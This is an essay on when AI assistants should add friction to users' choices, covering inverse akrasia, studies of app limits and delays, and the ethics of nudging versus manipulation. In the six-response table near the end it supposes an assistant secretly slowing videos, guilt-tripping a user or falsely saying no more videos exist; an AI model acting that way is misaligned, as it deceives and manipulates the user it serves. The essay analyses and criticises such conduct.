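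Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, adapts a distinction from Allan Gibbard. A person *accepts* a norm if it moves them because it fits something they care about. They are *in the grip of* a norm if it moves them through habit, upbringing or social pressure alone. His example of the second is someone who has kept kosher since childhood and realises that the rules mean nothing to them. Ruth accepts her rule if she cares about her health and thinks the chicken affects it. She is in its grip if she has no such concern and just feels that people like her shouldn't eat fried food. Her wish not to want the chicken, and even a belief that she is addicted to it, could come from the same pressure.

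But a norm that Ruth feels bound by can still be good advice. If her doctor is worried about her blood pressure, it matters little that she first heard about salt from a magazine. So the chicken is the better choice only if eating it weekly does her little harm and gives her something worth having. Her enjoyment can be the reason she overlooked, because people who make rules about food often forget to count pleasure.

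Modern philosophers use "enkrasia" to mean acting as one judges best. Rudy-Hiller calls it "inverse enkrasia" when the judgment a person successfully follows is mistaken. His examples are moral, such as a version of Huck who overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in. Ruth would show it if she cooked every Wednesday, enjoyed her dinners less and gained nothing in health. An assistant that judged itself by how often she kept her resolution would count this as a success.

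### Regretting too much restraint

Some evidence suggests that people do restrain themselves too much. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan use the medical word for long-sightedness to mean giving too much weight to the future. In one study, people recalled a choice between work and pleasure from either the past week or five years earlier. Those who had chosen work regretted it more if the choice was five years old. In another, students thought back to a winter break that was either recent or a year old, and alumni thought back to breaks 40 years earlier. The further back people looked, the more they wished they had enjoyed themselves and the less they worried about having been idle.

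In a second paper, from 2008, Keinan and Kivetz reported that consumers who imagined what they would regret in the distant future chose more indulgently. The same two researchers wrote both papers, so an independent replication would add more evidence than the second paper does.

The alumni's answers also have limits as evidence. The alumni belonged to a different generation from the students. They had also all graduated, so any who wished they had studied less already knew that things had turned out all right. People who did not graduate because they had idled through their winters might remember those winters differently.

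Decades later, people are also unlikely to wish they had watched more short videos. An alumnus might well wish he had spent more evenings with his friends, which supports Daniel's game if his friends are playing. It is a weaker defense of Ines's late nights, which she may remember as time she could have spent on something more enjoyable. Still, the way regret changes over time affects how an assistant should ask about it. If it asks Ines only on Wednesday, when her guilt and headache are fresh, she will tend to say she should have been stricter. She might answer differently if it asked a few months later about how she spent the winter.

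### Whose values decide

People often describe a conflict like Ines's by saying that one side is the real person. In five experiments reported in 2015, George Newman, Julian De Freitas and Joshua Knobe found that participants tended to believe everyone has a true self that draws them towards what is morally good. Since participants used their own values to decide what was good, they tended to place a character's true self on the side they agreed with. Where they placed it also affected whether they thought the character had shown weakness of will. In an earlier paper, Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe had found that observers with different moral values disagreed, in line with those values, about the same person's true self.

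So a developer who thinks short videos are rubbish will probably feel that the real Ines is the one who spoke on Sunday, while a developer who thinks people are too hard on themselves will feel that the real Ines is the one laughing at a video at 12:40. Either could mistake this feeling for an insight into her. Language models may have similar biases because they learn from human writing and human raters, but these experiments tested only people.

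Llobera Trias reports that Manuel Vargas raises the same problem for inverse akrasia. A neighbour of Huck's who approved of slavery would agree that Huck acted against his judgment, but would call it ordinary akrasia because he would think the act was the worse choice. Llobera Trias sets such cases aside without concluding that the neighbour might be right about slavery. He concentrates on cases in which the person later decides that the act was better and can name the reason that moved them.

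His example is a scout leader travelling home exhausted after two weeks at camp, who decides not to give up his seat on the metro to anyone. An elderly woman who has trouble walking gets on, and he finds himself standing up with a smile. He still thinks he had good reasons to stay seated, but he is glad he stood and knows he did it for her. If Ines says at the weekend that she needed to laugh after Tuesday's shift, and is still glad she stayed up, she meets the same test.

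This test lets the user judge, so it suits an assistant. It would miss Huck, who never decides that he was right to lie, and it would miss anyone like Emily for the first few years. It can also give the wrong answer, because people make excuses afterwards as well as at the time.

Rudy-Hiller recommends that philosophers stop talking about real selves when they discuss moral responsibility. If Huck had turned Jim in, he would have deserved blame even if this didn't reflect anything he truly cared about. That argument concerns blame, not what is good for Ruth, but the idea of a real self isn't much help with her dinner either. Arpaly told Marshall that people can feel alienated from a burst of anger or their first white hairs, though both are still theirs. Ruth's appetite and her resolution are both hers in this sense. An assistant needs to know which choice would do her more good, and she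 could be wrong about that in either direction.

### An excuse for any habit

A company that earns money from use could abuse this idea by answering every complaint about late-night scrolling with the claim that users' choices are wiser than their resolutions. Inverse akrasia doesn't justify that claim, because by definition the act has to be better for the user, and further use isn't evidence that it was. But the company may be the one judging whether the act was better, and it has a financial interest in the answer as well as the ordinary human bias.

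We can expose the excuse by looking at how the company treats lapses that cost it money. Suppose its users resolve to practise Spanish daily in one of its apps but keep skipping lessons. If the company reminds these users of their goals, yet says that people who scroll past midnight know what they are doing, it is following its revenue rather than a theory about human judgment. A company that sells diet plans can have the opposite bias. It does better when Ruth feels guilty, so it has a reason to treat her disavowal as wisdom.

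Even a well-founded doubt about a disavowal justifies very little. It may be a reason not to slow Ines down, or to ask her whether midnight is still the right limit, but not to start the next video before she asks for it or to argue her out of her resolution.

### Signs to look for

An assistant will seldom have enough evidence to conclude that a user's disavowal is mistaken, but it can have stronger or weaker reasons to doubt it.

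| What the assistant might learn | Reason to doubt the disavowal | Reason to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| What the habit gives the user | Something specific, which they mention without needing an excuse | Nothing that they can name |
| When they choose it | Mostly when they need what it gives them | Whenever it is available |
| How they feel about it later | Glad the next day and months later | Sorry the next day and months later |
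| Where the resolution came from | A trend, a critical remark or one bad mood | Repeated experience of what the habit costs |
| How the resolution has held up | They repeat it dutifully and can't say what it is for | They give the same good reason each time and have made an effort to keep it |
| What happens when they keep it | They are no better off, or worse | They are pleased and things go better |

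The table omits how often the user has broken the resolution, because we would expect repeated lapses whether the resolution is wise or foolish. The fifth row draws on Tenenbaum, who finds it easier to call an act akratic when it goes against a judgment the person formed for good reasons and held steadily.

The harm a wrong guess could do also matters. If an assistant wrongly doubts Daniel's resolution on the night his essay is due, he may lose marks that he can't recover, whereas Ines loses some sleep if it wrongly doubts hers on a single night. Trusting a resolution can also be the more dangerous mistake. An assistant that helped Tenenbaum's diner avoid desserts would be helping him do what was hurting him, so it should be quicker to question a resolution to eat less than one to watch fewer videos.

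## Whether friction works: delays, limits, reminders and AI assistants

Even if an assistant has good reason to trust Ines's midnight resolution, friction is worth adding only if it makes her more likely to stop and the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Most of the evidence on whether friction works comes from phones, because an app can log every time someone opens TikTok and how long they stay.

### Limits and payments

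*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports one of the largest experiments. About 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, Phone Dashboard closed the app, and in most cases the user couldn't reopen it immediately. Limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Over 12 weeks, people with this tool used the apps 22 minutes (16%) less per day than people without it.

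A separate random draw decided who would earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. While the payments lasted, they reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, which was much more than the limits did. After the payments ended, recipients still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that using something less now makes a person want it less later. If Ines is similar, her second week of early nights should be easier than her first.

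Allcott and colleagues combined the two results to estimate how much app use self-control problems cause, meaning use beyond what people would have chosen for themselves in advance. They started from the 22 minutes and assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely. This is cautious, because if the limits removed only half the problem, the whole problem would be about twice as large. They then used the payment results to estimate how much use on one day increases later use. In their model, people without self-control problems would use the apps for 48 minutes a day less in the long run, a 31% drop from their starting use.

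A simplified calculation shows how 22 can grow to 48. If every minute of use eventually led to another 0.54 minutes, removing 22 minutes would remove a further 12, then about 6 more, and so on. The total would be

22 / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 48

So the experiment measured 22 minutes, and the other 26 come from the model, which assumes, among other things, that habits fade at a constant rate. If habits compound in this way, we might expect the effect of the limits to grow over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly, perhaps because some people lost motivation. The 31% also covers web browsers, not just social media.

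In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) emphasise how much people differ. They estimate that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also report that the payments slightly improved an overall measure of well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. The limits improved it by 0.04, which could be chance. They warn that short videos have become far more popular since the 2020 experiment, and that their surveys guided participants through choosing limits. Offering the tool without that guidance would probably have done less.

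The brief also describes a test in which, when a limit ran out, some participants could extend it immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Allcott and colleagues are still analysing this comparison, but they say even a short delay might work because someone who has to wait two minutes for more time is choosing for the near future and may be less tempted.

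In Ines's earlier example, the extra hour was worth 1.2 to her at midnight but −1.2 in the morning because of her present bias. If a two-minute wait is enough to make the videos feel like something in the future, she prefers to sleep, as she did in the morning. But once the wait ends, the videos are immediate again and she wants them again, so in this model the delay helps only if she puts the phone down before then.

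### A pause before the app opens

Much shorter delays also seem to change what people do. The app one sec interrupts people when they try to open another app they have chosen in advance, such as Instagram. It usually shows a breathing animation for six seconds, then lets them continue or leave the other app closed. A nudge shifts behaviour by changing how options are presented, while leaving every option open and easy to choose. One sec is a self-nudge because people set it up for themselves.

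*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app. By the end they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. So for every 100 attempts in the first week there were about 63 in the last, and users went through with roughly 40 of those. That is a fall of about 60%, close to the published 57% fall in openings.

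The study had no comparison group. People tend to install an app like this when they are most unhappy about their phone use, and some would have cut down anyway. Riedel developed one sec, and its website lists Grüning as lead scientist. The website also advertises the result as a 57% reduction in "app usage", although the figure measures app openings, not time spent.

An online experiment with 500 people tested the parts of the intervention separately. The option to back out reduced use the most, the delay also reduced it, and a message encouraging people to reflect had no effect. This suggests that a "stop for tonight" button next to "play more" might help Ines more than a sentence about what she said on Sunday. Her own words might still work better than the experiment's message, which didn't remind people of their own resolutions.

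In *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) examined logs from 1,039 existing users of one sec, covering 13.4 weeks on average. Attempts to open the chosen apps fell steeply at first and levelled off after about 20 days. Over the same period, people became less likely to back out of opening an app. Haliburton and colleagues suggest that the remaining openings were more deliberate. Several users agreed, but one said that after a couple of months the wait was just something they had to get through.

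About 27% of the users stopped using one sec for at least two days. Their attempts to open the chosen apps rose sharply just before a break and were high again in the first hour after it, then dropped back within hours. Users were most likely to start a break on a Friday and end it on a Sunday, so some breaks may have been planned weekends off. Haliburton and colleagues conclude that the effect of friction ends when the friction is removed. This seems likely, but they could not see what people did during the breaks. They also had no data on people who had already abandoned the app, so it probably looks more successful in the logs than it is.

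Better evidence on time spent comes from the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), an experiment with 269 people aged 13 to 17. After two weeks of ordinary use, the participants spent four weeks with one of three randomly assigned versions of one sec:

- **Waiting:** a six-second pause every time they opened a social media app, followed by the choice to continue or not.
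- **Planning:** a screen on which they entered how long they meant to stay, a reminder when the time was up, and a small task to complete if they wanted more.
- **Reflection:** questions about why they were opening the app and how they felt, but only on every fifth visit.

Reflection changed very little, but the questions appeared too rarely for this to be a fair test of it. The other two versions had much larger effects.

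| Change from the first two weeks | Waiting | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Time on social media per day | −36% | −31% |
| Visits per day | −59% | −38% |
| Average length of a visit | +40% | +27% |
| Time per day among heavy users | −42% | −37% |
| Time between the last use at night and the first the next day | +15 minutes | +16.5 minutes |

With the six-second wait, the teenagers made less than half as many visits but stayed longer each time, so their total time fell much less than their number of visits. The same could be true of the 57% in the earlier study.

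Every group had some form of friction, so the experiment can't rule out that the teenagers would have cut down anyway. Such a trend probably doesn't explain most of the change, because the reflection group barely cut down. The waiting group could also back out each time, so the six-second delay may not account for its whole reduction. Grüning and Riedel worked on this experiment too.

The teenagers spent about an hour a day less on social media, but their satisfaction with it, sense of connection and well-being stayed the same. This suggests that friction need not spoil people's enjoyment, though the reduction did not make the teenagers noticeably happier either. Planning reduced use by 36% among those with low self-control and by 25% among those with high self-control. The authority gives two incompatible descriptions of how the effect of waiting varied with self-control.

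### Pop-ups and reactance

Friction can also make people want the thing it is meant to discourage. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea of reactance, the resistance people feel when their freedom to choose seems threatened. A person who feels that someone is taking an option away may get angry, find the option more attractive, and choose it partly to show that they still can. At 12:40, Ines could fully agree with a reminder and still press play because she resents being reminded.

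*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people dismissed timers, disabled reminders and gave up on lockout apps because they felt too controlled. People may resist gentler friction less. In *InteractOut*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made taps and swipes slightly harder on 42 people's phones in a five-week study. This reduced use by 15.6% more than a timed lockout did, and people found it more acceptable.

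Meinhardt and colleagues tested whether friction would work better if it increased gradually. For seven days, an app on 104 people's phones detected when they had been scrolling through short videos for more than 15 minutes. It then did one of three things at random: show a pop-up suggesting a break, make the videos steadily harder to see, or make the phone vibrate more and more. The last two built up over about three and a half minutes.

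The pop-up got people to stop soonest, but their opinion of it fell rapidly if they didn't stop straight away, while their opinion of the visual effect stayed steadier as it built up. People with low impulsivity rated all three types of friction about the same. Very impulsive people did best with the pop-up, possibly because the gradual effects were too subtle for them. The study did not compare any of the three with no friction, and a week is too short to show whether people would have learned to swipe the pop-up away.

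In an earlier study, Meinhardt and colleagues found that sleepy people were more willing to accept an interruption but less likely to act on it. So Ines might respond politely to a reminder at 12:40 and carry on watching. They also cite another team's study, in which software that blocked distractions helped people with low self-control to focus but stressed people with high self-control.

Reminders can also wear off quickly. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* used features built into iPhones and found that people's old pattern of use began to return after a few days. The Wellspent trial, reported in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, randomly assigned half of 70 iPhone users to an app that showed full-screen reminders when they passed a limit they had set themselves. Over three weeks, those given the app cut the time they spent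 on their most troublesome apps. But the follow-up paper, *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, reported no significant improvement in problematic social media use or in people's confidence that they could control it.

### An assistant that reads the screen

A pause before opening an app suits Daniel less well, because he may use the same laptop, and even the same website, both to write his essay and to avoid it. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewee who had to turn off a blocker to study on YouTube and then got distracted there.

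Choi and colleagues built an AI assistant that reads the screen instead. The user types what they intend to do and answers a couple of clarifying questions. Every two seconds, a language model compares the screen with that intention and produces a distraction score. If the user seems to be off task, the assistant sends a notification, which they can dismiss.

Twenty-two people spent a week using this assistant, a week with a simple reminder of their intention on the screen, and a week with a program that only recorded what they did. The language model estimated that they were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the simple reminder. The difference is slightly under three minutes in an average session of about 46 minutes.

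A language model's judgment also triggered the notifications, so people could have improved their results by learning what set them off. Participants' own ratings of how well they kept to their intentions rose from 4.23 to 4.44 out of 5, but these ratings correlated only weakly with the model's estimates (−0.20).

The participants also found the assistant more disruptive than the alternatives. In interviews, nine of the 22 complained that it interrupted their work or added to it. They marked 31% of the judgments they gave feedback on as incorrect, but they gave feedback in only 90 sessions, so this isn't a reliable error rate. Some were uneasy about privacy. One turned the assistant off when dealing with payments, and another was impressed and concerned that it told them not to get distracted while they were messaging other people.

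Better wording might make interruptions more welcome. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a study in which a language model wrote pop-ups to suit a person's boredom, stress or inertia, which increased acceptance by up to 22.5%. But some of the benefit may not require monitoring. In Choi and colleagues' study, 17 of the 22 participants said that typing an intention helped them when they had only the simple reminder. Daniel could tell his assistant that he means to work on the essay for the next hour without having it watch his screen.

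### The dispute over nudges in general

Many of these studies are small, and small studies are more likely to be published when they find striking results than when they find nothing. The same problem affects research on nudges in general. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Maier and colleagues replied the same year that the average fell to 0.04, and might be zero, after they adjusted for publication bias. They did not rule out that some nudges work well.

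Also in 2022, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of this problem by obtaining the full records of two American organisations that test nudges for governments. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised the behaviour it was meant to encourage by 1.4 percentage points. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

These averages include many letters, emails and changes of default, so they can't predict how a delay would affect Ines. But they are a reason to trust the large experiment by Allcott and colleagues, who registered their analysis plan, more than a trial with 22 people. The averages also give a rough idea of how small the effect of friction might be when an organisation applies it to everyone.

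A small effect can still justify a small cost. Let *p* be the share of people who stop because of a delay, *B* the benefit to each of them, and *c* the cost of the delay to everyone who has to wait. The delay is worthwhile overall if

*pB* > *c*

If *p* is 0.36, as the one sec study might suggest, the benefit of stopping has to be about three times the burden of the wait. If *p* is only 0.014, the benefit has to be about 71 times the burden. At that lower value, if lost time is the only burden, a six-second wait would be worthwhile if stopping is worth about seven minutes of a person's time, which is plausible for Ines. A ten-minute wait would be worthwhile only if stopping is worth about 12 hours. Resentment would add to the burden of both waits.

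### People who did not ask for it

Most participants had chosen their friction in some way. Users of one sec had installed it and picked which apps it should interrupt. Participants set their own limits in Allcott and colleagues' study and typed their own intentions in Choi and colleagues' study. The Danish teenagers did not choose their version of the app, but they had agreed to take part and received an incentive. None of these experiments tested an assistant that delayed a user's request for a video without the user's prior agreement.

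This probably makes the results better than they would be for an assistant that slowed everyone down. Allcott and colleagues found larger effects among people more interested in reducing their use, and about 42% of their participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. People who haven't agreed to a delay also have more reason to resent it.

People may also keep using friction for longer when they choose it themselves. *Empowering students to achieve their device use goals* (2024) describes a workshop in which 280 university students thought about their goals and then picked tools to suit them. Of those who replied to a follow-up one to three months later, 95% were still using at least one tool. Students who had given up were probably less likely to reply, so the figure for the whole group is probably lower.

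For someone like Ines who wants help, the evidence supports a short pause with an easy way to stop, or a time limit she sets herself. Time limits have kept most of their effect for 12 weeks, and a six-second pause has done so for four weeks, but she will probably return to late nights if she turns them off. A reminder alone is less promising, especially when she is tired. Daniel would probably benefit more from stating what he wants to get done before he starts than from waiting six seconds every time he opens his laptop.

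Researchers have tested friction much less on decisions like Ruth's. *Digital nudging techniques for behaviour change in lifestyle medicine* reviews studies in which people recorded their meals, for instance by photographing them, and became more aware of how they ate. This doesn't show that a delay would stop Ruth from ordering. Her chicken already takes perhaps 40 minutes to arrive. If that wait doesn't make her prefer cooking, another ten minutes probably won't either. Instead of adding a delay, her agent might do better to show her a quick dinner she likes beside the usual order.

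## When added friction is a fair nudge and when it is manipulation

Friction can work and still be wrong to use. A ten-second pause with a stated reason and a feed that secretly slows down after midnight might get Ines to bed equally early, but she would probably resent only the slow feed if she found out how each one worked.

### Better off by whose judgment

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" with their 2008 book *Nudge*. They define a nudge as any feature of the setting of a choice that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or greatly changing their economic incentives. People must also be able to avoid it easily, without much time or expense. The ten-second pause fits this definition. A ten-minute wait is doubtful because it would last longer than most of the videos Ines watches, and a lock that lasts until morning is not a nudge.

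Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) applies this standard to different people. Luke has heart disease, wants to take his medicine and sometimes forgets, so he is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits when cigarette packets begin to carry graphic pictures of disease. Sunstein describes Ted as both a planner who wants to stop and a doer who smokes. The pictures help the planner, and they meet the standard because Ted welcomes them beforehand and afterwards.

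Ines is like Ted only if she would welcome the friction too. Her remark on Sunday suggests that she might, and on Wednesday she may be grateful for it, but applying the standard this way leaves out what she thinks at 12:40. People sometimes approve even at the time. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him at once. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, regards the thanks as crucial to the story. If Ines says "good point" after a pause and puts the phone down, we have the same kind of evidence about her.

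Gratitude that comes only afterwards is weaker evidence. In another of Sunstein's examples, Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan and is content with it, but she would have been equally content with an expensive default. Sunstein accepts that the standard can't be used to choose between the plans, and suggests looking directly at her welfare or at what well-informed people pick for themselves. If Ines would be happy on Wednesday whichever way the assistant had pushed her, her happiness isn't a reason to push her towards bed.

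Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "as judged by themselves". Sometimes they mean what people would choose if they made no errors, which assumes that each person has a rational agent inside them, an idea Sugden and his colleagues reject. At other times they mean a judgment that people actually hold and admit to acting against. Sugden thinks the second meaning is clear but covers far fewer people. He imagines Jane, who keeps choosing cake in a cafeteria. She might say that she has resolved not to eat cake very often, but doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. If she says this calmly, away from the cake, nobody can claim that eating it goes against her own judgment. Ruth might say the same about her chicken.

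Sunstein replied that people do admit to self-control problems. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said yes. This doesn't answer Sugden, because someone can have such an issue without thinking that watching tonight's video is an example of it. The question also began by telling people that many others believe they have one. Sugden (2017) stood by his criticism.

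Lang (2025) discusses the same difficulty for AI advisers in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asking whether an adviser should hold on to the values a user started with or follow every change in them. He recommends that it reason with the user and sometimes ask outright whether they are giving in or have reconsidered. That seems reasonable when the user has ten minutes on a Sunday afternoon, but at 12:40 the conversation would itself add friction, and a tired person would find it harder to think the question through.

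### Choosing the route and choosing the destination

Thaler and Sunstein acknowledge that nudges are paternalistic. Sunstein compares a nudge to satellite navigation, which finds a better route than the driver would but lets the driver choose the destination. He calls this paternalism about means, as opposed to ends. If Ines has decided to stop scrolling at midnight and the assistant chooses to help her by adding a pause, it is paternalistic about means. If its developer slows down every user after midnight because late scrolling is bad for people, the developer is choosing their ends.

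The distinction between means and ends is not sharp, because most ends are also means to something else. Ines probably wants to be off her phone by midnight so that she can feel rested. An assistant that took rest to be her real aim could decide that she should also give up evening coffee, and call that a means too. A more general aim lets a developer justify imposing more on her, so it is safer to stay close to what she asked for.

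The comparison with satellite navigation can also be used to argue against adding friction. A driver who set the device for home an hour ago can enter the address of a bar, and it will direct her there without comment. By analogy, Ines's request for another video is a new destination. Someone who wants the assistant to slow her down has to explain why Sunday's instruction still counts, for example because she made a resolution with nights like this in mind. So the distinction rules out imposing a bedtime on her, but it doesn't settle which of her two instructions a developer should follow.

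Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system built to help people flourish can become paternalistic if it contains hidden values, pushes everyone towards a narrow set of them and passes this off as kindness. They want people to remain free to choose a system that just follows instructions.

### What makes an influence manipulative

An influence can be manipulative even if it serves Ines's own aim. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but disagree about what it is.

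In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective choice. The word "sufficiently" makes this a matter of degree. On his view, manipulation fails to treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, and it tends to leave them worse off because the manipulator usually knows or cares less about their interests than they do. But many innocent influences don't appeal to reflection either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for an interview, which is little guide to how someone will look or behave on an ordinary day.

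Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A person can also go wrong by paying too much attention to something that hardly matters. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this theory influencer-centred because it depends on what the influencer is trying to do. On this theory, the manipulator does wrong by trying to make another person's thoughts or feelings fall short of standards the manipulator accepts. Anne Barnhill's version uses objective ideals instead, and adds that the influence typically works against the person's own interest.

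*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. In one example, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and some friends show off the finest ones in front of you. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulation, because you can see what the friends are doing and take it into account. Other friends know that you worry about your weight and that you agree you shouldn't drink tonight. They quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues say these friends manipulated you, even though the articles may be accurate and you made the better choice, because you thought the decision was your own when somebody else had arranged it. They think manipulation is wrong because it takes away people's authorship of their decisions and so threatens their autonomy.

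### Six ways to slow Ines down

Suppose Ines asks for another video at 12:40 and her assistant can respond in any of six ways. The table shows which of these count as manipulative under each account.

| Response | Sunstein | Noggle | Susser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-second pause, with its length and reason on the screen | No | No | No |
| "On Sunday you said you wanted to be off your phone by midnight." | No | No | No |
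| "I thought your patients mattered to you." | Mostly yes | Yes, if the developer thinks one late night doesn't deserve that much guilt | No |
| Videos that load slowly, with no explanation | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to make her blame the connection | Yes |
| Deliberately duller suggestions, with no explanation | Yes | Depends on what she takes the suggestions to be | Yes |
| "I couldn't find any more like that," when it could | Yes | Yes | Yes |

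The pause is the easiest to defend, though it may not work the way people expect. In the experiment on the parts of one sec, a delay reduced use, while a message encouraging reflection had no effect, so Ines might give up just because waiting is boring. Still, the pause gives her a reason and time to consider it, which should satisfy Sunstein even if she doesn't spend the ten seconds reflecting.

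Quoting her own words is harmless if the assistant does it fairly. But if she added on Monday that nights before a day off don't count, and tonight is one of those, quoting only Sunday's remark would draw her attention away from the fact that matters most, which Noggle would object to. Repeating the remark after every video would be nagging, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as a standard example of pressure that some philosophers consider manipulative even though it falls short of coercion.

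The accounts differ most over the remark about patients. Ines, who is a nurse, can see that the assistant is trying to make her feel guilty. Susser and colleagues say that a person facing a guilt trip like this either can't resist, and so is coerced, or can resist and gives in for a bad reason. This seems too simple, because a tired person can know what a remark is for and still feel dreadful, without finding the feeling either irresistible or a reason for anything. Noggle's account deals with this better, because what matters under it is whether the guilt fits what she has done. But it is harder to apply to an assistant. If a language model produces the remark on its own and nobody at the company wanted it, there may be no influencer with the intention that the theory requires, even though Ines would feel just as bad.

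Slow loading deceives less overtly than a false statement. It works best if Ines thinks her connection is poor, in which case she acts on a false belief that the developer wanted her to have. If she just loses interest without forming any belief about the delay, there is less to object to on Noggle's account, but the influence is still hidden from her.

Duller suggestions are the hardest case for Noggle's account. If Ines assumes the assistant is showing her the funniest videos it can find, the assistant has misled her. If she takes the suggestions for a more or less random selection, she may have no false belief, and boredom is an appropriate reaction to boring videos. For Susser and colleagues, this case closely resembles the articles about calories.

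The assistant has to put the videos in some order, but that doesn't excuse secretly choosing one that works against what Ines has just asked for. A developer might reply that no order is neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of argument with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

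The false claim is manipulative on all three accounts, even if it gave Ines a better night. A few philosophers think manipulative nudges can sometimes be justified, but this one seems hard to justify because the assistant could have shown Ines her words from Sunday instead.

### Does a nudge still work when people know about it?

Several experiments suggest that some nudges still work when people know about them, which weakens the case for keeping nudges secret. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form had one answer already selected. People tended to keep that answer even when the researchers explained what they had done and offered a chance to revise.

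Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) found something similar with contributions to climate protection. A suggested default amount increased what people gave, even when the researchers disclosed its possible influence, its purpose or both. In a Dutch field experiment, Floor Kroese and colleagues (2016) had station snack shops move healthier food next to the till. Sales of that food rose, including at a shop where a sign explained why it had been moved.

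None of these experiments delayed a tired person who had asked for a video. Users of one sec are a closer comparison, because they know why the breathing animation appears and it still seems to reduce their app use. But unlike Ines, they chose the delay.

These results mean that no one can justify hiding a nudge by saying that disclosure would stop it from working, but also that disclosure gives people only limited protection. If a warning leaves the effect of a default intact, a company can disclose a nudge that serves its own interests and lose very little. Disclosure works better against the worst items in the table. For example, if an assistant told Ines that it was only pretending it couldn't find any more, she would ask again.

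### When the setting changes for each person

A shop that puts fruit at eye level does so for every customer. Anyone can look along the shelves, compare another branch or ask the manager about it. Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" in a 2017 paper for a nudge that draws on large amounts of data and keeps adjusting to the individual. Ines's assistant might learn that she gives up after four seconds of loading after a bad shift but waits nine on other nights. It could then set the delay to match. Nobody else would see the same delay, so she would have nothing to compare it with.

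Susser and colleagues give three reasons why digital technology makes manipulation easier. Companies collect data that reveal people's weaknesses, their products can adapt to each person's weaknesses, and one product can reach millions or even billions of people. In a shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they define online manipulation as covert influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how a person makes decisions. A delay tuned to Ines's impatience fits this definition closely.

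*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues, however, that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so critics who say a technology reduces autonomy need evidence beyond the fact that it manipulates people. If this is right, secretly slowing Ines's videos on one night might leave her as capable of running her life as before. It would still mislead her, and she could reasonably object to that alone.

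In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein replies to a related worry, that nudges insult people's ability to choose for themselves. He points out that reminders and warnings put people in a better position to choose, and that other nudges still leave them free to choose differently. That is a fair defence of showing Ines the time, but it is less convincing for a ranking she can't see, because she can't easily avoid an influence she doesn't know about.

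Many of these objections don't apply when people nudge themselves. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *The citizen choice architect*, argue that the methods behind nudges give ordinary people many tools for self-control. Someone who moves the biscuits to a high shelf knows why they are there and can move them back. If Ines turns on a ten-second pause herself, nobody is replacing her judgment with their own, and the influence isn't hidden.

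A self-nudge can still go wrong in an app, because the company decides which options the user gets. If the bedtime setting offers nothing later than 11 p.m., or adds a message she didn't ask for that makes her feel guilty, the company is doing some of the nudging.

### Friction against leaving

Companies also use friction to keep people from stopping. Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for deliberate obstacles that discourage people from doing something. Susser and colleagues describe, for example, how Uber's app responded when drivers tried to log off, by showing them messages that demand was very high or that they were $10 away from making $330. They see this as an attempt to exploit people's preoccupation with goals, even arbitrary ones.

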